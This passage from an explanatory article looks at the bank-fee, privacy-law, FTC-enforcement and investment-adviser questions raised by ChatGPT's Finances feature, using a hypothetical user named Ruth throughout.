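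Both sides have a point about cost and competition, so the size of the fee matters more than whether banks charge one. A fee that covers the cost of answering a request would be easy to defend, but one that a small app can't afford would protect the bank from competition, whatever the bank's reason for it.

The Kentucky court did not settle the question of fees, because it set out the arguments but did not analyze them separately before concluding that the banks were likely to win their case. The CFPB is reportedly considering a compromise in which a bank would answer a certain number of requests for free and could charge for the rest.

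### JPMorgan's agreement with Plaid

JPMorgan and Plaid announced a new data access agreement in September 2025. It includes a pricing structure, but the companies did not disclose the prices. The public also cannot tell what counts as a billable request or how much of the cost reaches apps such as ChatGPT. When the CFPB asked for comments that fall, banks and technology companies both cited JPMorgan's fees as a preview of what would happen if the ban ended, but they disagreed about whether that was good, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Data Fees Take Center Stage in Open Banking Battle* (2025).

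Suppose a bank charged a one-cent fee each time Plaid checked an account for new transactions. Plaid typically checks one to four times a day, so each login would cost 30 cents to $1.20 a month. For an app with a million linked logins, the fees would total $300,000 to $1.2 million a month.

If the first 30 checks each month were free, checking once a day would cost nothing, while checking four times a day would cost 90 cents a month. An app would have a reason to check less often, and Ruth's lunch might take a day to show up in her dining budget instead of a few hours.

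OpenAI could probably absorb such costs more easily than a small budgeting app, so high fees might leave users with fewer alternatives to ChatGPT. So far, fees have not stopped OpenAI from offering Chase connections. It opened Finances to free users more than a year after JPMorgan's agreement with Plaid.

JPMorgan is stricter about letting AI act on accounts. In October 2026, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside AI agents move money or pay bills from customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). This should not affect Finances, which only reads data, but it would be an obstacle if OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to pay Ruth's rent from her Chase account.

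### Does the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act cover OpenAI?

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the main federal law on financial privacy. It requires financial institutions to explain how they share customers' personal information, let customers opt out of some sharing, and keep the data secure. Chase may still send Ruth's transactions to Plaid because the act lets banks share data with a customer's consent.

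The law defines a financial institution by its activities, so a company can qualify without being a bank. Those activities include giving financial advice and processing financial data. Plaid almost certainly qualifies, because its main business is moving bank data.

It is less clear whether OpenAI counts as a financial institution. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which applies the law to most companies that are not banks, asks whether a company is "significantly engaged" in financial activities. For example, cashing a customer's check does not make a grocery store a financial institution.

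No court or regulator appears to have decided whether OpenAI is covered. OpenAI can argue that it isn't, because it is a general AI company and Finances is one feature among many. The argument for coverage is that Finances has its own page in ChatGPT, stores people's bank records and helps them plan debt payments and investments. That argument grew stronger when OpenAI opened Finances to free users.

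Whether the FTC's security rule covers OpenAI would matter most after a security failure. A covered company must have a written security program and must notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone has obtained unencrypted information about 500 or more customers. If OpenAI is not covered, those duties do not apply, though state data breach laws still might.

Even then, the law would probably limit how OpenAI uses the data. A company that receives customer information from a financial institution under the consent exception can generally use it only for the purpose the customer agreed to. If Ruth agreed to share her transactions to "track and manage your finances," OpenAI would find it hard to justify using them to choose ads. But she could not sue OpenAI under this law, because only government agencies can enforce it.

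Congress is considering an update, the GUARD Financial Data Act. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the bill would limit companies to data that is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for each stated purpose and require them to disclose more about how they use AI. It would also override state privacy and security laws for institutions covered by Gramm-Leach-Bliley, so those institutions could avoid stricter state rules.

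The bill would still allow password-based connections. Aggregators would have to explain the risks and let customers opt out, but a bank could not block these connections for customers who had not opted out.

### What the FTC can enforce

The FTC can take action against OpenAI without classifying it as a financial institution. The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses, including breaking a privacy promise.

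OpenAI has made several specific promises about Finances. If Ruth disconnects on December 5 and OpenAI still has her synced transactions in March, without a legal reason to keep them or another disclosed exception, the FTC could argue that OpenAI deceived her. The FTC could argue the same if OpenAI sold her data to an advertiser.

The FTC would have a harder time bringing a case where OpenAI has promised little. OpenAI's ad policy appears to let it use a conversation about Ruth's bank balance to choose an ad. To challenge that as unfair, the FTC would have to show that this use causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid, and that the harm outweighs the benefits. OpenAI could reply that Ruth can avoid this by turning off personalized ads or paying for a plan without ads.

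The FTC also tends to act after harm has occurred. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under the FTC Act, although it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. But it can make a company delete models trained on misused data, as it did in 2021 with the photo app Everalbum, which had used customers' photos to build facial recognition models.

OpenAI may also fall under the CFPB, which has power over companies that give consumers financial advice or process their financial data. State attorneys general can enforce state laws against deceptive practices. Users have brought private suits over ChatGPT conversations, though not specifically over Finances.

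### Is ChatGPT an "unregulated AI tool"?

Shannon Reid, the president of Osaic, said in November 2026 that there is no way she would give her bank account information to a "totally unregulated AI tool that I know nothing about" (Cohen, 2026, *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*).

Osaic is a wealth-management firm with more than 10,000 advisers, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people to take their money questions to a human. Reid uses ChatGPT and Claude herself, said she would love help finding subscriptions she is overpaying for, and accepts that not everyone needs an adviser. Osaic is also experimenting with Claude in its own business.

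Reid's phrase "totally unregulated" is wrong if taken literally, because the FTC can act if OpenAI breaks its promises, and financial privacy law probably limits how OpenAI uses bank data. She has a stronger case if she means that ChatGPT does not face the rules that apply to her own firm's advisers. People who give investment advice for a living generally have to register or work for a registered firm, which regulators can inspect. A registered investment adviser must act in the client's interest and disclose conflicts.

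OpenAI accepts none of these duties for ChatGPT. It says ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, registered investment adviser or broker-dealer, and that users are responsible for their own financial decisions. If ChatGPT recommends a savings plan that Ruth cannot afford, she cannot complain that it broke an adviser's duty. OpenAI also does not promise that ChatGPT will recommend the cheapest suitable product.

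That statement does not settle whether the law requires OpenAI to register. The test under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 is whether a company is in the business of advising people about securities, such as stocks and bonds, for compensation, regardless of whether it calls itself an adviser.

Much of what Finances does falls outside that law because it doesn't involve securities, such as telling Ruth how to pay off her credit card or cut her grocery bill. Advice on whether to sell her Fidelity shares does involve securities. Publishers of general investment commentary do not have to register, but ChatGPT can base its answer on Ruth's own holdings, debts and goals, which looks more like an adviser's work than a newsletter. OpenAI could respond that it sells a general chatbot and offers information for planning, not recommendations. It is unclear whether the Securities and Exchange Commission,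 which enforces the law, accepts that distinction for Finances.
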